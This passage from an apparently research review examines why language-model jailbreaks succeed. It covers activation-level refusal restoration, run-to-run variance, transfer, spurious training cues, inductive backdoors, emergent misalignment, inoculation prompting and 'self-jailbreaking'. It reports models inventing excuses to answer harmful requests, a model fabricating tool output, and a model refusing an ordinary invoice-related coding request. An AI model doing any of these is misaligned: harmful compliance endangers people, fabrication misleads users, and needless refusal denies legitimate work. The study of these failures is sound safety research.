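where $h$ is the activation of one token in the jailbreak, $h_{\text{plain}}$ is that of a matching token in the plain request, and $v$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If a feature for dangerous requests has strength 0.2 in the jailbreak and 1.7 in the plain request, LOCA raises it to 1.7 and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

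Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on three families of models, using jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. Llama 3.1 8B needed six to eight changes on average in its early layers to restore refusal. At layers where the method worked reliably, Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, Qwen3 8B ten and Gemma 2 2B twelve. Earlier methods changed the activation of every token in the prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens. LOCA did better because it treats each token separately and recalculates after each change.

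In the early layers of Llama and Gemma 2, most of the changes were to tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, a growing share were to punctuation and the markers after the request. This is consistent with the evidence that a model first represents what the user is asking and then, at the markers, determines whether to refuse.

In one case study, a prompt about a fictional "Developer Mode" got Llama to answer a question about illegal firearms. Llama refused again after two changes in a middle layer, which strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmful requests and weakened one that usually responds to requests for computer code. The jailbreak may therefore have worked partly by making the request look like a programming task.

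In an earlier layer, it took five changes to make the model refuse the same jailbreak, and these made much less sense. One weakened a feature associated with newsletters and website cookies. The last strengthened a feature that usually appears with harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread that feature.

LOCA also measures success mainly by the first word of the answer. For 10% of the eligible Llama jailbreaks, the jailbroken answer and the original refusal began with the same word, such as "I", so the method had nothing to correct. When the researchers judged whole answers to 50 Llama jailbreaks instead, LOCA still beat the two older methods.

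Surprisingly, matching the request tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. The researchers suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, some of LOCA's changes may restore a general danger signal without undoing what the jailbreak did. LOCA also doesn't settle whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. It can explain each prompt separately, but these explanations would be evidence of separate mechanisms only if they differed consistently between families.

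### Where a change happens and why the model learned it

None of these methods can show whether a model learned a link by accident. Suppose that adding "walk me through", the refusal trigger in the invented dataset, moves a prompt two units along the refusal direction, and that naming a nerve agent does the same. Removing the direction would cancel both effects. Developers would want only the nerve agent to have this effect, but the activations don't show which effect was intended. The Assistant Axis and the probes for who is speaking have the same limitation.

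Some internal differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts may have nothing to do with safety training. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) distinguished the two using the activations of several kinds of model, including pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. In those models, the difference may just reflect that jailbreaks are unusual text, since there was no refusal to overcome.

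Internal evidence still helps researchers decide what to look for in the training data. The "Developer Mode" case suggests that Llama may have learned to treat anything resembling a coding request as safe. A researcher with access to the data could count how often coding requests are paired with refusals and with answers, then retrain the model with more examples of harmful coding requests paired with refusals. If "Developer Mode" then stopped working while other personas worked as well as before, the association with code would explain the jailbreak much better than a general weakening of refusal would.

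## Does training decide which jailbreaks work?

One way to test whether training data decides which jailbreaks work is to retrain a model on different data and check which ones still work, but the two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to their data. Pretraining starts from random weights and goes through the text in a random order, so even a second run on the same text produces a different model. If "Developer Mode" fails on the retrained model, the cause may be the new data or chance differences between the training runs.

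### 150 models with the same safety training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures how large these chance differences are. The researchers started with 75 pretrained models from the public DataDecide collection, each with 1 billion parameters. The models cover 25 data recipes, which are bodies of text with different sources and filtering, with three pretraining runs per recipe. The researchers then made two post-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 150 models.

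Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers recorded the share of answers that weren't refusals, and then they correlated these shares between each pair of models. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

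where $r$ is the measured correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and each $\rho$ is the correlation we would expect between a model's results and a repeat of the same test on it. If $r$ is 0.77 and both values of $\rho$ are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.81.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Success of one model's weakest tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | Chance that a 10 to 20 point lead of one attack template over another reverses |
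|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% | 2% |
| The same data recipe, different runs | 0.811 | 93% | 25% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% | 27% |

The correlations are easier to interpret if we assume that a model's weaknesses are the sum of four independent parts: one common to all 150 models, one from the recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the order of the post-training examples. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variation that comes from the parts they have in common. Under this assumption, about 78% of the variation is common to all the models, 3% comes from the recipe, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the order of the post-training examples.

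Most of the variation is therefore common to all the models, and most of the rest comes from chance differences between individual runs. Training data could still matter a lot, even though the recipe accounts for only a small share. All the models had the same refusal examples, and two large collections of text can contain many of the same patterns, such as numbered lists in helpful answers. Associations learned from those shared examples or patterns would count as common to all the models.

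Some of what the models have in common is also unsurprising, because almost any model refuses the plainest harmful requests and answers when the strongest templates are used. A template is a reusable jailbreak text with a gap for the request. The researchers had 1,212 prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests, so they could estimate the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, and subtract both. After that, the correlation between models from the same run exceeded the correlation between models from different runs on the same data by 0.525, up from 0.210. Mostly the same templates are strong across runs, but the runs differ much more in which template works with which request.

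A ranking of attacks on one model is unreliable for another. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model from the same training run 67% of the time, but only 27% of the time when the second model came from another run with the same data.

### How accidental are the differences?

The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and the same order of data. Only the hardware, software and rounding could vary. The two new models correlated at 0.844 with each other and with the original, barely above the 0.814 for ordinary separate runs on that data. The rounding differences were a few parts in a million after the first training step, but they grew until the models had different weaknesses.

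A weakness found in only one training run can still be a learned association, because training data usually contain several cues that predict the same thing. If "walk me through" and "step by step" both tend to precede refusals, one run might come to rely on the first and another on the second. Both would have learned an accidental link from the data, but which link each learned would depend on chance. The study doesn't distinguish such weaknesses from those that correspond to nothing in the data.

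The models' internals suggest that different runs learn a similar refusal mechanism, but that it responds differently to the same prompts. Each run arranges its activations differently, so the refusal directions of two runs were nearly at right angles, and removing one run's direction from the other's model had almost no effect. After the researchers found a rotation that lined up the two models' activations on the same instructions, the borrowed direction worked 90% as well as the model's own, averaged over 12 models. When a prompt's position along the refusal direction differed between two runs, the run with the higher position usually refused more often.

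The recipe matters more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. It accounts for 49% of the variation in models' average rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of post-training. The 49% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%. It is consistent with the 3% above, because a recipe can make a model slightly weaker on every prompt without changing which prompts are most effective. Even so, testing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time.

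These results come from very small models. The effect of the run was similar at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a large commercial model, whose developers also train against known attacks. The automatic judge was also inaccurate. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a human check lowered that to 27.8%. The main result held when people labelled the answers of four of the models, though the difference between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe fell from 0.203 to 0.156.

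The figure of 0.984 means that chance changes very little when a researcher keeps the same pretrained model and repeats only the post-training. If she changes the post-training data and sees a large change in which jailbreaks work, the data is probably the cause. She would still need to repeat the experiment on several pretraining runs to find out whether the result is specific to one.

### Transfer between different models

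Angell and colleagues compared a much more varied set of 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored each answer for how harmful and useful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average score, and counted it as successful on another model if the best of the ten answers got at least half the maximum score.

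To measure how similarly two models represent text, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, and then calculated how far the two sets of neighbours overlapped:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or one third. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No very similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

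Similar models often come from the same company and have similar safety training, which could by itself explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the imitator's own earlier refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks written for the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, although its training included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

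They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. The experiment shows that weaknesses depend partly on what a model learns from harmless text, but not that what the model learned was a mistake. For example, understanding ciphers is useful, but two models that both understand them will be open to the same cipher attacks.

The two studies fit together reasonably well. Models share many weaknesses, and they share more when their representations are more alike. Measuring neighbour overlap among the 75 pretraining runs would show whether it also explains why two runs on the same data differ.

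### Tracing a cue to its source

The most direct way to show that training data cause an unwanted behaviour is to find the examples responsible, change them and train again. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all of its post-training data. Developers assemble such data from many separate sets, or chunks, each with its own accidental features. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding exercises. The finished model sometimes responds with code to formally worded questions unrelated to programming.

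To find links like this, the researchers had a language model list ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a bad answer, their tool finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the data and counts the prompt features that appear with them. For the unwanted code, formal vocabulary appeared with 831 of the 1,000 response features.

The researchers then retrained the model to test one of these links. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples pair a question that has a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with an answer that corrects it. The original model had learned to object to true premises too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This error became less common when the researchers removed some of the examples, and also when they added questions with true premises and ordinary answers. The retrained models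 still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

This is among the clearest demonstrations of an unintended association in a language model. The researchers traced the cue to the training data, and retraining with the cue balanced reduced the effect while keeping the behaviour developers wanted. They didn't examine the model's activations, and the behaviour is contradiction rather than refusal. But the 250 examples come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset also used in the Olmo 3 recipe, so refusal data can evidently teach this kind of association.

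Later training doesn't necessarily remove such a link. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, problems containing LaTeX, a typesetting code, often have solutions that use a Python tool. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems made the model act as if it were using the tool 50% more often. It had no access to the tool, so it invented the output and got more answers wrong. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on maths.

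Commercial models show similar behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary coding request containing words such as "invoice" and "voucher", saying it might be illegal. Without the training data, nobody outside Anthropic can check what caused the refusal. Models don't learn every accidental pattern. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the examples for several tasks. The higher share often, but not always, made models worse.

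### Links that aren't in the data

Models sometimes learn far more than their training examples contain. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant gave a 19th-century name for a bird species. Afterwards the model answered as if it were the 19th century, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. In its answers, the United States had 38 states and the telegraph was a major recent invention.

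The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule. Training favours a character $c$ according to how well it explains the examples and how plausible it was beforehand:

$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid c)\,P(c)$$

The old bird names in the training examples could come from a 19th-century speaker or from a modern speaker who uses old names only for birds. Pretraining text contains many speakers of the first kind and probably none of the second. If the first kind is a hundred times more plausible before training, and both fit the examples equally well, it is still a hundred times more plausible after training. This explanation came after the results, and the researchers say it wouldn't have let them predict the effect of a new dataset.

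In another experiment, researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each was harmless and not enough to identify him on its own. The researchers gave them a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary examples. The trained model took on Hitler's character when a prompt used the format and behaved normally otherwise.

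In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator, even though this cue wasn't in the training data. The model had combined its new role with information about the films from its earlier training.

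These results weaken the first of the four tests for an unintended association, in which researchers look for the cue next to the behaviour in the training data. Someone searching the Terminator examples for "1984" would find nothing. A jailbreak could depend on a similar link, learned from some combination of post-training and earlier training, and a search of the refusal data would miss it.

### Repairs that leave a cue behind

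Training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it behave badly in general, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of preventing or repairing it. All three looked successful on ordinary questions, but the bad behaviour returned when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

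The first repair was to dilute the bad training examples with good ones. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the system message asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. A similar experiment mixed poisonous recipes for fish dishes with safe recipes without fish. With 20% poisonous recipes, the model gave no bad answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were bad.

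The second repair was to train on good examples after the bad ones. With 10,000 good examples, bad answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, and the rate of bad answers with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%. This worked much better than dilution, though the instruction still had a small effect.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples in two ways, by changing how it behaves everywhere or by changing only in situations that share some cue with those examples. Good examples correct the general change but do little to undo the specific one, because they rarely include the cue. Refusal training corrects a model's tendency to answer harmful requests in the kinds of prompt it covers, but it may likewise leave that tendency intact elsewhere. This is only an analogy, because none of these experiments tested jailbreaks of refusal.

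### Inoculation prompting

In the third repair, inoculation prompting, developers give each bad training example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and leave that instruction out when people use the model.

An experiment with two harmless habits in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) shows how instructions in the training data can change what a model learns. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, but often in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so fitting the examples didn't require a change to the model's usual language, but it did require learning to write in capitals.

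Whether an instruction works as inoculation depends on its content. An instruction that mentioned errors in the code worked against emergent misalignment, while a very similar one that didn't mention them had no effect. In another test, the researchers taught a model the invented fact that a character called Alice writes in capitals. Instructions that depended on such a fact worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

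Inoculation risks teaching the model to behave badly whenever it sees something like the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation on the 90 Hitler examples. The model trained without it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the distinctive format, while seven of ten models retrained with it did so at most 1% of the time. But the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the training instruction, which asked for an unexpected character in role-play, back into the prompt. The retrained models also called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

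The meaning of the instruction was therefore at most part of the cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar problem with an invented word as the cue. Bad behaviour often returned even when the prompt negated the sentence that contained the word, though the effect varied widely between training runs.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better way to predict which prompts bring a behaviour back. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The smaller model then gave bad answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% with the original instruction. Other instructions produced rates in between.

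For each instruction, the researchers compared the model's activations just before it answered with the average activation for the training examples. They also measured how similar the instruction's wording was to the original instruction, using a separate model that compares the meaning of texts. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often the behaviour returned. The second behaviour comes from a version of the capital-letters experiment.

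| Behaviour and model | Similar activations | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Bad answers, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The activations predicted the return of the behaviour better in every case. Evidently, an instruction can look quite different from the original and still put the model in a similar internal state. The result is only a correlation, because Kwon and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed. If it also holds for jailbreaks, developers can't find the dangerous prompts just by looking for text that resembles the training data.

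Inoculation may still be useful in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has started to use it when training Claude. In that training, the model learns from its own answers and reasons before answering, and both seem to help. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the original instruction brought back bad answers 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. In another, a change that included adding reasoning to the training examples lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% in a DeepSeek model.

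Another option is to use no instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach these weights while the model learns from the mixed examples, then remove them. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker surprising cues than inoculation prompting did. But it also preserved less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep, and versions that preserved more of it left more cues.

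### When maths training weakens refusal

Harmless training can weaken refusal without teaching the model any obvious cue. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that developers had further trained to reason step by step about maths, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in StrongREJECT. After this training, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. The scoring was fairly lenient about what counted as harmful, but it was the same before and after training.

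The models often generated their own justifications for answering harmful requests. Asked how to steal customers' card details, one model wrote that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the request hadn't mentioned this, and answered. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The justifications resemble those that attackers supply in persuasion attacks.

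The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked whether the same requests were safe, they correctly called them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. To test what the excuses did, Yong and Bach located the sentence that contained one and had the model rewrite it until the excuse was gone. The original sentences moved the model's activations towards compliance and reduced perceived harm, as measured along an internal direction. The rewritten sentences had almost no effect. When the researchers increased perceived harm after an excuse, the model refused more often.

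The origin of the excuses is less clear. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found that these contained none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". As with the 19th-century birds, the behaviour went well beyond the examples. A likely reason is that training on the examples rewarded finding a way to answer, and the model already knew from pretraining how people justify doing so. If so, competing objectives would explain the excuses without an accidental cue.

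After retraining with just 50 examples of reasoning about safety policy added to the 1,000, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on maths and science. Each added example works through what a published usage policy allows before giving an answer. The reasoning in about 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still contained an excuse, but the model had learned to refuse anyway.

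### What a successful repair can prove

Most repairs add training examples. Training on past-tense refusals stopped the past-tense attack, and training on replies that begin harmfully and then refuse made imposed openings less effective. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes a more general approach, treating a jailbreak as a change in form that shouldn't affect the answer. It pairs 100 plain harmful requests with jailbroken versions and trains the model to give both the same refusal. As with the past-tense training, success wouldn't show whether the jailbreaks had worked because the model learned a misleading link or because its training had a gap.

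Some repairs use no examples of the attack. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trains a model on unlabeled prompts, rewarding answers the model is confident in. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then resisted 99.6% of attempts on average across 20 kinds of attack, up from about 82%. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trains models on trick questions, which teach them to be wary of a question's premise. This made them more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings, though after further safety training they also refused more harmless requests.

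A general increase in caution or a stronger harmfulness signal can stop an attack whatever makes the attack work, so the second result doesn't show that jailbreaks work because models see too few trick questions. Murray and colleagues' retraining is much more informative because it changed one suspected cue and checked that the related, intended behaviour survived. The closest equivalent for refusal is Xue and colleagues' training on harmless requests built from the remnants of harmful ones, which reduced over-refusal but made attacks slightly more successful.

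*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning about safety before it answers. This training raised the share of jailbreaks that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resisted in a test from WildJailbreak from 84% to 100%. The result doesn't show whether the model stopped associating those prompts with compliance or still has the same first inclination and corrects it while reasoning. Testing the trained model with its reasoning turned off would help to distinguish these explanations. If the attacks that used to work succeeded again, the reasoning had been compensating for the weakness.

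External classifiers are the clearest example of a fix that provides no evidence about what the model learned, because they can block every harmful answer without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their classifiers, so if a jailbreak works on Mythos but fails on Fable, the underlying model has the same weakness in both. Classifiers may also explain some of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests.

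A classifier can also learn accidental associations, as WildGuard does with polite refusals. An attack on a chatbot protected by a classifier has to get past the learned cues of both, and a failed attack doesn't show which one stopped it.
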